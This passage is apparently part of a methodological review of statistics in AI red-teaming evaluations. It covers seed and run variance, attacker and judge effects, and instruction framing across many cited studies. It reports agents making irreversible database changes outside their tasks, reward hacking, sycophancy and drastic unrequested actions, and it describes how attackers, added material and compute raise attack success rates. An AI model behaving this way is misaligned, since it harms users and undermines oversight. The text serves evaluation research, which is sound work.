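The detailed version would have looked eight times as good if only seed 42 had been run, while the simple version would have looked better with only seed 1337. Over the four seeds other than 42, each version had seven findings in total. The 95% interval for the difference between the means runs from about −5 to 11, so the experiment can't show which version is better. Bhatt and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend averaging over several seeds.

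Most of their other experiments used only seed 42, which weakens some of their claims. They report that giving the search bonus points for promising behaviour cut the number of findings by 94%, from 16 to 1. But with every other seed, the same search without bonuses produced only 0 to 4 findings, so the fall from 16 to 1 could easily be chance.

The seed is also not the only source of the spread in the table. The target sampled its replies at temperature 0.7, and each seed was run only once. In a separate test, three one-minute runs with the same seed gave 7, 0 and 0 findings. For the simple version, the seed may have no effect at all. Rare events that occur independently at a constant rate have a variance equal to their mean, and here the variance is 1.7 and the mean is 1.8.

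The detailed version has a variance of 42.8, far above its mean, because one run had 16 findings. Findings probably come in clusters, since a search that reaches a productive situation can return to it repeatedly. All 16 findings were of the same type, and no other run produced more than one type, so a tester who counted types of weakness would have recorded either 0 or 1 in every run.

The counts are also a poor guide to real attacks, because Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of findings were false alarms and do not report verified attacks for these ten runs. The study is good evidence that a comparison based on one seed can mislead, but it doesn't measure how much the number of successful attacks varies.

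Repeated runs can also produce a similar number of findings but not the same ones. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes an agent that scanned the same version of Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times with identical settings. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 possible bugs. Together, the scans reported 243 different ones, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. By the Good-Turing estimate, an eleventh scan would add five or six more. Many of these reports may be worthless, but the scans were also inconsistent in reporting real vulnerabilities. The candidates the agent examined included five vulnerabilities that Pillow's developers later fixed. The agent reported four of them at least once in the ten scans, but a typical scan reported only one.

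Agents seem more consistent about which weakness they exploit when their attacks have to work in practice. In *MobileCybench* (2026), agents tried to build working attacks on mobile apps, with two attempts for each combination of agent, app and conditions. At least one attempt succeeded in 77 combinations, and both did in 47. A single attempt per combination would have succeeded in about 62 of the 77 on average. When both attempts succeeded and the researchers could compare the causes, the agent had exploited the same vulnerability both times in 42 of 44 cases.

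### What three repeats can show

Many researchers run an evaluation once and repeat a small part of it as a check. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that manage a user's money and accounts can be talked into harmful actions. GPT-5.4 played the attacker in 320 tasks, for example by posing as a relative in trouble. To check whether results from single runs were stable, the researchers repeated two groups of tasks three times against three targets.

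The percentages they report fit groups of ten and six tasks, and the last column gives the counts that would produce them.

| Target and group of tasks | Mean attack success rate | Standard deviation (points) | Successes in the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, social apps | 13.3% | 5.8 | 1, 1, 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4, agent's own funds | 33.3% | 0.0 | 2, 2, 2 of 6 |
| GLM-5, social apps | 13.3% | 5.8 | 1, 1, 2 of 10 |
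| GLM-5, agent's own funds | 11.1% | 9.6 | 0, 1, 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B, social apps | 53.3% | 11.5 | 4, 6, 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, agent's own funds | 38.9% | 9.6 | 2, 2, 3 of 6 |

Each standard deviation depends on the results of one or two tasks. If one more attack had succeeded in one of GPT-5.4's runs on the second group, the standard deviation would have been 9.6 instead of zero. Even with a standard deviation of zero, the attacker may have succeeded on a different two tasks each time.

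By the same calculation as for attacker seeds, a standard deviation of 5.8 points from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 3 to 36 points. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on planning and scheduling problems, also uses three repeats and reports the standard deviations as descriptions only, without confidence intervals. Three repeats give even less information about a single task. If an attack works half the time, all three attempts will have the same outcome in a quarter of cases.

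Across the six conditions together, He and colleagues observed just over a quarter of the variance between runs that we would expect if all the tasks in a group were equally hard. So the attacker probably tended to succeed on the same tasks each time, with an intraclass correlation of very roughly 0.7.

He and colleagues also argue that the large number of tasks keeps their overall scores stable, and their repeated runs support this. The results imply that the score on a single task has a standard deviation of about 23 points between runs. If tasks vary independently, the standard deviation would be about 1.8 points for a score over the 160 tasks in one language and about 5 points for a score over the 20 tasks in one area, such as shopping.

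They attribute all of this variation to the attacker, because a program checks the target's tool calls to determine whether the attack succeeded. But the target is also a language model and chooses those tool calls, so the repeats measured the combined randomness of the attacker and the target.

Repeats can also look reassuring because the success rate is near its maximum, where it can't vary much whatever happens on individual tries. *SALSA* (2026) reports a rate of 98.6% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five seeds, for a trained attack generator that had 100 tries at each request. The researchers did not repeat their tests on commercial models, where each extra seed would have required 10,000 paid replies. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), two of three models got a perfect score in all 18 of their runs, so only the third showed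 any variation.

### Damage that a single run misses

A safety test often has to detect behaviour that appears in only a few runs. Khurdi's study of business-software agents, which involved no attacker, measures how often a single run would miss such behaviour. Each model did each of 20 tasks 8, 16 or 32 times at temperature 0.6. A program compared the database before and after each run and counted any irreversible change outside the task as damage.

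No combination of model and task did damage in every run, and the highest rate was 12 runs out of 16. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. A single run of that task would have missed the problem 84% of the time. Among the four models that Khurdi used to develop the tasks, 13 combinations did damage at least once in eight runs. On average, a single run of one of these combinations would miss the damage 80% of the time.

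The 57.5% miss rate in Khurdi's main test group comes from only five damaging combinations. He had decided in advance that he needed at least eight to confirm the rate, so he reports it only as a description. The 80% figure comes from the models he used while designing the tasks. He also designed the tasks so that damage would be frequent but not certain, so the study is a poor guide to how common such cases are in ordinary use. None of the five combinations failed every time, but a sample that small is compatible with up to 45% of damaging combinations doing so.

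The 80% is probably too low because the average includes only combinations that did damage at least once in eight runs. A combination that does damage in 2% of runs would be included only 15% of the time, so the average leaves out most of the cases that a single run is most likely to miss.

An attacker that keeps trying within a run could make the target fail more consistently. Claude fully succeeded in all 58 undisturbed runs, which shows that some attacks work nearly every time. Even so, one clean run is weak evidence that a weakness is absent.

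### Steady averages and unsteady tasks

Overall scores on large benchmarks vary much less than these single-task results. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three coding models with two scaffolds at two temperatures. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, but this gap grows with the number of runs. The standard deviations were only 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, the difference between two single runs of the same agent has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a two-point lead in a single-run comparison could easily be chance.

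A steady average does not require steady tasks. If the agent has a chance p of solving each task and the tasks vary independently, then

variance of the overall score = average of p(1 − p) / number of tasks

If each of 500 tasks were a coin flip, the score would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, because lucky and unlucky results would mostly cancel out. With ten tasks, it would be 16 points.

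The formula can also be used to estimate the average p(1 − p) from the standard deviation between runs. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of bugs on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. That implies an average p(1 − p) of 0.11, so two runs would disagree on about 22% of the bugs. This is consistent with the agent's results over five attempts. It would solve 52.9% of the bugs at least once but only 15.5% every time, so 37% would be solved on some attempts and not others.

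In other repeated tests, changes in individual results largely cancelled out in the total score. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web pages, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both of two runs on 278 tasks, even though 17.3% of the results changed, about 24 in each direction. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports two runs of an agent that tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The agent reproduced 56 in the first run and 52 in the second, including 11 only in the first and 7 only in the second.

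The variation is usually concentrated in a minority of borderline tasks. *Patch-to-PoC* reports only one more success from repeated retries of the 37 cases that had failed twice. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents repeated each task five times, and the score on the median task hardly changed. But of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time, and a tester could not identify those 12 from the overall pass rate.

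Decisions to refuse may be less stable than ordinary task results. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), GPT-5.5's result changed over three runs on 9.6% of the tasks an agent should carry out and 16.2% of the tasks it should decline. For Kimi K2.5 at temperature 0, the figures were 23.2% and 37.3%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that even when models received the same harmful prompts repeatedly, they switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Some of those switches may come from the judge. *The Great Pretender* (2026) found that the judge's settings can also shift attack success rates.

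The cancellation fails when something affects many tasks at once, such as an outage or an attacker that uses the same bad strategy in every scenario.

### Which verdicts depend on individual results

If independent run-to-run noise is the only concern, one run of several hundred scenarios is enough to support a conclusion such as "the average success rate is below 5%", provided that the observed rate is well below that limit. The tester still has to account for the choice of scenarios and for the effects of a shared phrasing or attacker seed, which repeating the same setup would not reveal.

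Scores for categories of attack are less reliable, because each category contains only a few scenarios. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which attacks agents through the skills they load, ran the same 60 attack cases three times. The overall success rate was fairly stable. The number of successes stayed the same across all three runs in 16 of 30 categories and changed in the other 14. The paper takes this as a sign that category results are reasonably stable too, but with an average of only two cases per category, a report could easily have named a different weakest category after each run.

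Deciding whether a particular weakness exists, or whether a developer has fixed it, depends entirely on individual results. Suppose an attack exploits a weakness in 30% of runs. If the tester tries the attack once more after a patch, it will fail 70% of the time even if the patch did nothing. The average success rate over 300 scenarios wouldn't help either, because removing this weakness completely would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points.

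## How much results depend on the attacker, its instructions and the phrasing

Repeating a run with the same attacker can't show how much the result depends on the choice of attacker. Another team testing the same target would probably choose a different attacker model and give it different instructions and material. Studies that vary these choices seem to disagree about how much the attacker matters. In one, the target accounts for more of the variation in results than the attacker or the judge, and in another the attacker accounts for three-quarters of it. Much of this disagreement comes from which models the researchers included.

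### When the target matters most

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleAudit, a tool for organisations that have to choose between models but whose language or field has no safety benchmark. An attacker questions the target over several turns, and a judge grades each conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. The tool converts the average grade into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means safer.

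To find out what affects this score, they tested combinations of targets, attackers and judges on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. All the models were versions of Qwen3.5. The targets came in three sizes, each in its ordinary form and in a modified form that no longer refuses requests. The attackers and judges came in four sizes, and neither was smaller than the target. Each combination had ten reruns. Judges of different sizes scored the same conversations, so differences between their scores came only from the judging.

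The researchers report partial eta squared for each factor, which is the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the statistical model leaves unexplained. It was 0.52 for the target (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62), 0.28 for the attacker and 0.25 for the judge.

These figures add up to 1.05, so they can't be shares of one total. Each figure's denominator leaves out the other two factors. On a common scale where the unexplained variation is 100 units, the target contributes about 107 units, the attacker 40 and the judge 33. The target then accounts for 38% of the total, the attacker for 14% and the judge for 12%, with 36% unexplained. The conversion is approximate because small attackers never faced large targets, but the target's share is still clearly larger than the attacker's or the judge's.

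The unexplained 36% includes more than noise between reruns. The statistical model has only main effects, so when an attacker does well against one target and badly against another, that difference also counts as unexplained. The reruns changed the attacker's and the target's random choices together, so the data can't show how much variation came from each.

Half of the targets had lost their ability to refuse, which could by itself make the choice of target look important, so Gautam and colleagues analysed those targets separately from the rest.

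| Targets included | Target | Attacker | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary versions only | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Versions without refusals only | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The target had the largest share in both groups, so the simple form of the objection fails. But for the ordinary versions, the ones a buyer would compare, the intervals for target and attacker overlap slightly. Every figure also rises when the analysis leaves out half of the targets, which is strange because a wider range of targets should increase the target's share.

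### The same checks on Petri

Gautam and colleagues then ran Petri 2.0 on the same scenarios, again with ten reruns and local models. They tested whether any of its 38 dimensions could serve as a safety score, and found that "concerning behaviour" could. It separated ordinary targets from those without refusals almost perfectly. Partial eta squared was largest for the target, at 0.81 among ordinary targets, 0.51 among those without refusals and 0.20 for all six together. It never exceeded 0.16 for the attacker or the judge.

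The 0.20 can't be right if the analysis treated the six targets as separate. Given the results for the two groups, the combined figure would have to be at least 0.43, even before counting the large difference between the groups. Perhaps the combined analysis treated both versions of each size as one target, which would count that difference as unexplained variation. The same mistake would explain the odd pattern in the SimpleAudit figures. The separate analyses are therefore safer to rely on than the headline 0.52.

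Another Petri dimension, "unprompted bizarre behaviour", mainly reflected the size of the model and hardly distinguished ordinary targets from those without refusals, even though the target's figure was about 0.5 and those of the attacker and judge were below 0.03. A score can therefore depend almost entirely on the target and still be a poor measure of safety. For "admirable behaviour", the judge's figure was at least as high as the target's. Thirteen of the 38 dimensions never registered anything.

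### Why a stronger attacker can hide differences

When Gautam and colleagues added GPT-5 as an attacker and judge, the attacker's partial eta squared rose from 0.28 to 0.39 and the target's fell to 0.46. With GPT-5 attacking, the differences between the ordinary targets' scores largely disappeared.

Any test with a lowest possible score can behave this way. Suppose a moderate attacker succeeds 20% of the time against one target and 40% against another. A much stronger attacker that adds 4 to both log-odds would succeed 93% and 97% of the time, shrinking the difference from 20 points to 4. A much weaker attacker that subtracts 4 would succeed about 0.5% and 1.2% of the time. The difference in log-odds is unchanged, but detecting it with either the stronger or the weaker attacker would take a very large number of attempts.

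Even a smaller increase in the attacker's strength had some effect. With the 35-billion-parameter model as both judge and attacker, the ordinary version of the smallest target scored higher than its version without refusals in 97% of pairs of runs. With the 122-billion-parameter model attacking instead, this fell to 89%. The stronger attacker lowered the ordinary version's scores, while the version without refusals was already scoring near the bottom.

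Gautam and colleagues conclude that testers who want to compare targets should use an attacker about as capable as the targets. That is reasonable for choosing between models that will face ordinary users. If the question is whether a determined adversary would succeed, a strong attacker's near-certain success against every target answers it, and a weaker attacker would only make the targets look safer. Testers who need both answers can run two attackers of different strength.

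The researchers also argue that differences between judges mostly cancel out in a comparison of two targets, but differences between attackers do not. Partial eta squared can't show this, because an attacker's main effect also cancels out. Only an interaction between attacker and target distorts the comparison, and their statistical model omits that interaction. Their better evidence is that GPT-5 narrowed the spread of scores.

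The difference between targets can also depend on the scenarios, which a design with one fixed set of eight can't detect. In a separate test with a single judge, Gautam and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 on four Norwegian and three English sets of scenarios. At 27 billion parameters, Qwen scored 16 points higher than Gemma on the Norwegian sets and 62 points higher on the English ones. The sets differed in content as well as language.

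### When the attacker matters most

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) paired each of seven attacker models with each of seven judge models and ran each of the 49 pairs once against the same target, Kimi K2.6. After each test, the software updates its record of which kinds of risk have produced failures, and it tends to choose those again. The judge's decisions therefore influence what the attacker tries next as well as how many failures the report counts.

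| Attacker | Average failure rate | Lowest and highest across judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 27.7–77.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 12.3–38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 16.7–34.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 15.0–28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 9.7–27.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 9.3–21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 8.1–22.0% |

The attacker's main effect accounted for 73.9% of the variation among the 49 failure rates, and the judge's for 5.6%. Much of the attacker's share is due to GPT-5.5. Without it, that share falls to about 40% and the judge's rises to about 22%. The standard deviation of the attackers' average rates is 15 percentage points with GPT-5.5 and 5 without it. A tester who picked one of the other six attackers at random would get a failure rate fairly close to the average for those six, but would not know that another model found more than twice as many failures.

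The remaining 20.5% of the variation combines real interactions between attacker and judge with run-to-run variation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two with one run per pair. Simple sampling error is too small to explain the remainder. With about 285 tests per run, as in the GPT-5.5 runs, a 25% failure rate has a standard error of 2.6 points if tests are independent, while the differences left after removing both main effects have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Either some pairs of models really work better together, or chance results early in the adaptive search affect the rest of the run.

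A second run of each pair would help show whether its failure rate is reproducible. Zhang and colleagues instead show that the running failure rates in the GPT-5.5 runs moved by no more than 1.5 points between the 225th test and the 285th. This doesn't show that another run would reach the same figure, because any running average flattens as tests accumulate. The last 60 tests are only 21% of the total, so even if their failure rate differed by five points from that of the earlier tests, the average would move by only about one point.

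These failure rates also say little about how often Kimi fails in ordinary use, since the software deliberately returns to its weak spots.

### How both results can be right

Gautam and colleagues tested attackers from a single model family against targets that differed greatly. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers from seven developers against one target, so the target's share of the variation was zero by design. Each percentage describes only the attackers and targets in that study.

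Removing the target from the SimpleAudit breakdown raises the attacker's share from 14% to only about 23%, so the fixed target explains part of the gap. The outlying attacker explains more of it. Noise probably matters too, because each CART figure averages hundreds of tests, while each SimpleAudit score covers eight scenarios.

For planning, variance components in percentage points or log-odds are more useful than shares of total variance, because adding a new target doesn't automatically change the attacker's component. These components still depend on which attackers the researchers chose, which is another reason to treat attacker models as fixed effects.

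### The instructions

The instructions given to attackers vary widely in length and detail. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some listed categories of harm with criteria for each, while others did not define what counted as harmful.

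They then tested how much such differences matter. They started with five instruction texts that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had used with human testers. A language model rewrote each text for three domains of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 instruction sets. The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with a standard automated method. Across five open-weight targets, this produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 had usable results. One judge model scored them all.

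Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions explicitly defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Medium-length instructions had the lowest success rate, at 14.9%, compared with 18.0% for short and 19.2% for long ones. Naming a broad area of harm led to a slightly higher success rate (18.3%) than naming a subtype (16.1%) or one specific harm (17.3%).

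Feffer and colleagues fitted a mixed model on the log-odds scale, with random effects for target, domain and original text. The third column below shows how a shift of one standard deviation would change a success rate of 17%, which is close to the overall average.

| Source | Variance (log-odds) | 17% becomes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.074 | 21% | 2.0% |
| Domain of harm | 0.046 | 20% | 1.3% |
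| Original instruction text | 0.021 | 19% | 0.6% |

The total in the last column also includes the conventional residual of 3.29 for yes-or-no results and about 0.23 for the measured properties of the instructions (level of detail, examples, definitions and length). Those properties account for about 6% of the total, compared with 2% for the target. The fixed residual makes every share look small, so the choice of target can still matter despite its 2% share.

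It also reflects the choice of targets, which were three Mistral models and two GLM models. When Feffer and colleagues added one proprietary frontier model, the target variance rose from 0.074 to 3.035. If the other components stayed the same, the target's share of the total variance would rise from 2% to nearly half. The paper's claim that instructions matter nearly as much as the target therefore holds for those five targets but probably not for a wider selection.

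The choice of original text mattered more in another test, where the frontier model both rewrote the instructions and carried out the attacks, against a slightly different group of targets. The variance between the original texts was 0.207, ten times as large as before, so one standard deviation would raise a 17% success rate to 24%. A more capable attacker may follow its instructions more closely, which would make their content matter more, but one such comparison can't establish that.

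These estimates are very rough because each facet has only three to five levels. By the chi-squared limits given earlier for the number of seeds, the target variance could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.6, and the domain variance from about 0.01 to 1.8. The attacker ran with a fixed seed at temperature 0, and each combination of text, domain and detail had a single wording, so the experiment gives no estimate of how much the results would change with another attacker seed or a pure paraphrase.

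The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than the sample of 20,812 attacks might imply. Whether the instructions contained either one depended on the original text, so the evidence is a comparison of five texts that also differed in many other ways. With the frontier attacker, neither effect was statistically significant until the researchers dropped the random effect for the original text. All four instruction properties then had p-values below 0.001. But dropping it treats thousands of attacks from the same text as independent evidence about that text, the same error that makes results from 50 scenarios with one phrasing look too precise.

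Instruction length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, had no significant effect on the frontier target by itself (p = 0.33). The study doesn't establish that adding examples or shortening the instructions will make an attacker stronger. It does give testers good reason to publish the instructions, or at least describe them, along with the success rate.

### Extra material for the attacker

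Attackers such as Petri's can also receive files and records to help them build a convincing situation. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes the behavior the attacker elicits from the target. They paired each of two attackers with each of two targets, ran about 20 audits per condition, and averaged the scores of three judges. In one condition, the attacker could browse the code of a real open-source program. In another, it could read transcripts of the target's earlier performance on a related benchmark.

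The effects were clearest for reward hacking, which here means that the target uses an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. Scores run from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more of the behaviour.

| Attacker and target | Nothing extra | Code | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol attacking DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol attacking Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
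| Grok 4.5 attacking DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 attacking Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The code lowered the scores in both pairs where they had room to fall. Slater and colleagues suggest that it may have tied the attacker to a less suitable situation, or that the target may have behaved better because the task looked more real. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. If the first is, the lower scores understate the problem, and if the second is, the scores without the code overstate how badly the target would behave in practice.

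The score rose considerably when the attacker received transcripts of the target's past behaviour, along with the abstract of the benchmark paper as background. In a follow-up, the abstract alone produced most of this increase, raising the score by several points, apparently because it gave the attacker a clearer idea of what to look for.

Even this depended on how the scenario described the behaviour. Slater and colleagues repeated the test with five scenarios that Anthropic researchers had written about reward hacking in different terms. A collection of code again lowered scores in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer had a clear effect.

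The code's effect on sycophancy scores differed between pairs. With GPT-5.6 Sol attacking, the code lowered DeepSeek's average score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. DeepSeek looked clearly more sycophantic than Grok without the code and slightly less so with it. The intervals with the code overlap, so the reversal may be chance, but the opposite changes in score are harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.001 for the interaction across all pairs).

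The extra material also affected whether some tests ran at all. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to test for harmful compliance, its provider blocked its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, except when it had the code. The researchers excluded these pairs from that analysis.

Seeing any of this required repeated audits. Judging by the published interval, single audits of Grok by Grok with nothing extra had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so comparing one audit with the code to one without could easily have shown half or double the true difference of 3.5 points.

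### More computing power for the attacker

Results can also change when the same attacker model uses more compute to write each message. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Petri's attacker draft several versions of each message, revise them after criticism and send the one that looked most like real use. Across 149 of Petri's scenarios, this raised the average score for concerning behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lowered it on GPT-5.5.

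The more realistic audits were less blatant and developed more slowly. GPT-5.5's high scores had come largely from drastic, unrequested actions in response to glaring wrongdoing, which the new audits did not contain. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that looked like part of routine work. Improving the attacker therefore changed which weaknesses it tested, and the targets had different weaknesses.

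The four targets didn't face quite the same attacker, because each target model also criticized the attacker's drafts. GPT-5.5's criticism kept the scenario's purpose in view in only 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. In a small test with GPT-5.5 as the target, the audits followed their scenarios more closely when Opus 4.8 was the critic instead. But Ahlqvist and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 still scored lower in scenarios that the audits did follow, so the difference in critics is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

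Longer audits with several branches used a similar amount of computing power. For all three targets in that comparison, the worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audit, but the branches were much less realistic. Part of the higher score comes from picking the worst of several branches.

### Which facets the studies varied

None of these five studies separately estimates the effects of attacker seed, target sampling, phrasing and run in one design. The two that repeat runs of the same setting let the attacker's and the target's random choices vary together, and the study with the most instruction sets has no repeated runs. Paraphrasing alone gets the least attention. Ahlqvist and colleagues added a reworded version of each of their 12 coding scenarios, but they did so to make the average less dependent on wording. The table covers each study's main experiment and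 that rewording, except that for CART it covers only the role experiment.

| Study | Targets | Attackers | Instructions, material or wording | Judges | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues | 6 | 4 sizes of one model | Fixed | 4 | 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 7 | Same starting settings, then adaptive | 7 | 1 |
| Feffer and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 45 instruction sets | 1 | 1, with a fixed seed |
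| Slater and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 3 levels of extra material | 3, averaged | About 20 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | 4 | 1, with and without extra computing power | 2 wordings of 12 coding scenarios | 2, averaged | 1 per scenario |

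## How much the judge adds

A judge can distort a success rate by giving different verdicts on the same transcript or by making the same mistake every time. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces the first kind of error but not the second, however many verdicts the tester collects.

A judge can be very repeatable and still untrustworthy. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 14 language models as judges picking the better of two answers. On one benchmark, Qwen 3 8B had a rerun reliability of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but it changed its choice on 37% of the items when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as repeatable and changed its choice on only 2%, so rerunning the two judges would not have shown which one to trust.

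### Verdicts that change on a rerun

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two OpenAI models as judges 50 times on each of 29 comparisons between good answers. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. These disagreements were concentrated in a minority of comparisons, and the median rate per comparison was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers, so the order, rather than chance, may have caused some of the changes.

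The majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. Taking a majority only recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found the same limit with safety judges. Going from three reruns to six gave a better estimate of how often verdicts changed by chance, but it did not remove the unreasonable changes beyond that level.

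*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) measured how an inconsistent judge affects attack success rates. The study used four attack methods, five open-weight targets, two sizes of the safety judge Llama Guard and five attacker seeds. An attack counted as successful only if all k verdicts were "harmful". Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations. For one attack method, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0.

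The judge's random draws therefore caused the drop. Monteuuis and colleagues also conclude that a single verdict overstates success, which doesn't follow. If a judge flags a reply with probability q each time, it flags that reply in all of ten independent verdicts with probability q¹⁰, which is only 35% for a reply it flags 90% of the time. Requiring more verdicts to agree can only lower the success rate, until only the replies that the judge always flags still count.

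The paper gives an example with ten replies. The judge always flags seven of them and flags each of the other three half the time. The table shows what three scoring rules would give if the tester scored the same replies many times.

| Rule | Expected success rate | Standard deviation between repeats |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per reply | 85% | 8.7 points |
| Average of ten verdicts | 85% | 2.7 points |
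| All ten verdicts must be "harmful" | 70% | 0.5 points |

Averaging reduces the noise without changing the expected rate. Unanimity gives the steadiest figure, but it counts only the replies the judge flags every time. This can filter out accidental false alarms, though it also discards real successes that the judge flags only most of the time.

The measured drops are also imprecise because the evaluation set had only ten prompts. The paper's appendix calculates confidence intervals as if there were 1,000 prompts and 5,000 results. With ten prompts and five seeds, the interval for a success rate of 80% runs from 67% to 89%, instead of 79% to 81%. Even the wider interval treats the five results for each prompt as independent.

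The paper gives conflicting results for the effect of the judge's temperature. According to the introduction, raising it from 0 to 1 inflates single-verdict success by up to 54 points, but the results section reports a fall of 15 to 54 points. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, occurred when all ten verdicts had to agree. The results section is probably right, because more randomness makes unanimity rarer, but this fall doesn't show how temperature affects the average verdict.

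At temperature 0, a judge gives its more likely verdict on a borderline reply almost every time, but this doesn't make the judge more accurate. Yagubyan still saw some verdicts change between reruns at this setting.

### Replacing the judge

Choosing a different judge can change the success rate far more than rerunning the same one. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source tool that sends prepared attacks to a model and checks the replies, mostly with fixed rules such as keyword searches. They had Grok 4.1 score the same replies from three target models. Grok's scores differed from Garak's on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them.

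In one category, the two judges disagreed on 97% of replies. If each had tossed a coin, they would have disagreed about half the time, so at least one must be consistently wrong. Rerunning Garak's rules would produce the same verdicts, so it wouldn't show whether those verdicts were wrong.

Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference for the 22 categories. Garak's own checks agreed with it on 72% of replies and Grok agreed on 89%, though Garak's checks did better than Grok in four categories. A majority vote of three language models reached 88%, slightly worse than Grok alone. GPT-5.2 itself agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of 200 replies.

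They also report that success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the judge. This is a worst case based on how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and the success rate would move that far only if every disagreement went the same way.

### Sharing the work among several judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, used generalizability theory to measure how much the choice of judge adds to the uncertainty of a score. Five models served as both targets and judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions with scores from 1 to 10. The researchers split the variance into scenario, generation (the target's sampling), judge and residual. For n scenarios, m replies to each, and K judges drawn from a panel of P,

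error variance = σ²(scenario)/n + σ²(generation)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + [σ²(judge)/K] × (P − K)/(P − 1)

The judge term is zero when the tester uses the whole panel of judges, because the tester is estimating the panel's average score. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 as the target, with one reply per question and one judge scoring every reply.

| Source | Component | Divided by | Contribution |
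|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.634 | 80 | 0.0079 |
| Generation | 0.076 | 80 | 0.0009 |
| Judge | 0.339 | 1 | 0.3390 |
| Residual | 0.564 | 80 | 0.0071 |
| Total | | | 0.3549 |

The standard error here is 0.60 points on the ten-point scale, and the judge contributes about 96% of the error variance. The judge's share is more than 94% for every target. One judge's strictness affects all 80 scores, just as a single attacker seed affected every score in the invented example with 50 scenarios.

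Zhu and colleagues solve this by assigning the judges in rotation. Each of the five judges scores 16 of the 80 replies, so their strictness and leniency cancel out. The standard error falls to 0.13 points with the same number of judge calls. The tester should shuffle the scenarios first, so that no judge gets all the questions on one topic. Picking a judge at random for each reply would give a standard error of 0.14, so most of the benefit comes from using several judges rather than from rotating them.

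Rotation also made rankings more stable. With five judge calls per question, a single judge's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of simulated repeats. The rate was 33% with randomly assigned judges, 27% when all five judges scored the same reply, and 20% with rotation.

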